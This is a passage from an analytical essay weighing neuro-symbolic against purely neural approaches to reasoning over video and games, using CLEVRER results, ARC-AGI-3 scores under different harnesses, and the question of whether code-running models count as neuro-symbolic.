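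Aloe kept the idea of objects but dropped the handwritten rules about collisions and the program that represented each question. A network called MONet, which learns without labels, divides each frame into objects and represents each one as a list of numbers. A transformer then compares every object in every frame with all the others and with the words of the question. During training, it also fills in objects that the researchers have hidden, which teaches it how objects move.

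Aloe also needed fewer labels. Its training required only the answers, while NS-DR's required labelled objects and a correct program for each question. Aloe matched the best earlier models with 40% less training data. On this test, removing the rules didn't increase the need for data, contrary to what the argument of Velasquez and colleagues would suggest.

The last row of the table fits Sutton's argument less well. When Ding and colleagues replaced the objects with features from a grid of image patches, Aloe fell behind both neuro-symbolic systems on every type of question. Dividing the video into objects was therefore essential, although a network learned to do this without hand-written definitions. Information about objects wasn't sufficient, since MAC (V+) also received it and answered only a quarter of the counterfactual questions correctly.

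CLEVRER provides little evidence about long recordings, and Aloe could require much more computation to process them. Its transformer compares every object in every frame with all the others, so going from ten seconds to an hour at the same frame rate multiplies the number of comparisons by about 130,000. Ding and colleagues also tested a version that compares the objects within each frame and then compares whole frames, which requires far fewer comparisons. Its accuracy on counterfactual questions was only 55.1%. This is still above DCL's 46.5%, but it suggests that a neural model may have to give up some accuracy to handle longer inputs.

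### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well AI systems solve unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, a model works out a static pattern from example inputs and outputs, so the task doesn't unfold over time. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is more relevant here because it puts a model into a turn-based game with no instructions, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

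The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model loses points for using more actions than a human baseline, and that the penalty is squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model earns 1% for that level. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model solved 60% of the games.

Every frontier model in the launch tests scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can carry over from earlier turns. The Standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

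| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra did better with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

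Since the model and the games were the same, much of the apparent limit on reasoning was a limit on how much information the model could retain. Systems that process long recordings also have to carry information forward, so a developer whose model loses information from forty minutes earlier may gain more from better context management than from a bigger network or a logic engine. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving the reasoning and how much from condensing the conversation.

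Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which used settings similar to those of the Provider Adapter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

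By contrast, in another test, a harness built with human knowledge of a particular game helped only with that game, as Sutton would predict. With this handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Who can claim Astra's result?

Besides ordinary sentences, Astra's notes contained a compact, code-like notation that recorded the positions of objects, ordered plans and the effects of controls. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He describes his reaction as very tentative and says the key question is how robust this ability is.

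Sutton's supporters could answer that no engineer wrote those symbols. Astra devised a notation for games it had never played, which is close to Sutton's wish for systems "that can discover like we can". On this view, symbols are useful, but developers don't need to supply them.

Nobody has shown that the notation caused the success. ARC Prize observed the notation in the records of play but did not report a test without it. The written symbols may also have been incomplete, because Astra did much better in the harness that also kept its hidden reasoning. Comparing Astra's scores when it keeps notes in this notation and in ordinary prose of the same length would show how much the notation contributes.

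### From games to footage

ARC Prize itself says that these games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Perception is an even more important difference for long sensor data. The near-perfect score with a handmade harness showed that models can read the game boards well enough. But glare, distance and parked vans can make a road camera's detector miss a child, and a model can't correct that error by being better at discovering rules.

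A player such as Astra can also experiment, for example by pressing a control to find out what it does. A system that searches last month's recordings can't rerun the events in them. Games also provide feedback, since finishing a level confirms that the player understood it. When a search misses a scene in a recording, usually nobody notices.

Games also contain a much higher proportion of useful information, because each turn can reveal something about the rules, while most of an hour of motorway footage is irrelevant to any given question. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore makes it more plausible that a neural model can reason about a sequence of events once it has the right facts, but doesn't show that it can extract those facts from 10,800 frames. Current models' accuracy on hour-long videos is more direct evidence, and it is already high on ordinary questions.

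### Models that write and run code

Many developers now combine neural and symbolic methods by giving a neural model tools, such as a code interpreter, an object detector or a database. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setting where it could run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the moving patrols. It then checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

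The same approach could work on footage. A model could run a detector over an hour of video, store the results in a table and write a short program to find every stretch in which a car stayed visible until a pedestrian appeared. The program would apply the same rule to every frame, however long the table was. But the detector's mistakes would remain in the table, and the model could write the wrong rule.

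Belle and Marcus count language models with code interpreters as neuro-symbolic because the interpreter manipulates symbols exactly, which the network doesn't do reliably by itself. This fits the broad definition in *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence* (Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022), which covers combinations of neural networks with symbolic approaches to computing. But Belle and Marcus acknowledge in a footnote that there is debate over whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true.

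The argument for treating a SAT solver differently from Python is that the solver is itself a method of reasoning, while Python only runs the program it is given. If a network wrote that program, the network did much of the reasoning. Calling every such system neuro-symbolic would also extend the term to any model that uses a calculator.

The narrower definition introduced earlier, with learned facts and explicit reasoning, gives different results for different kinds of tool use:

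| System | What works out the answer | Neuro-symbolic on the narrower definition? |
|---|---|---|
| NSVS-TL | A model checker | Yes |
| A model that writes and runs code on a detector's results | The code | Yes |
| A model that queries a database of detections | The database software, then the model | For the part the query works out |
| A model that calls a detector and answers in words | The model | No |
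| A model that keeps symbolic notes but runs no code | The model | No |

Which side appears to be right depends on how "neuro-symbolic" is defined. If running code is enough, many of the best current systems are neuro-symbolic, and Belle and Marcus can say that the industry has adopted their approach. But the term then includes systems in which a large neural model produced all the symbols, so their success is no evidence for hand-written rules. If the term requires built-in human knowledge, the same systems support Sutton, because a Python interpreter contains no knowledge of school zones and becomes more useful as the model that writes the code improves.

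Asking who wrote the rules and what carries them out is more informative, because experiments can separate the two. Researchers could measure the value of exact execution by having one model reason over the same detections in words and then in code. They could then replace the model's code with an expert's formula to measure the value of human knowledge. Repeating both comparisons with larger models and longer recordings would show whether either advantage shrinks as models grow, as Sutton expects.
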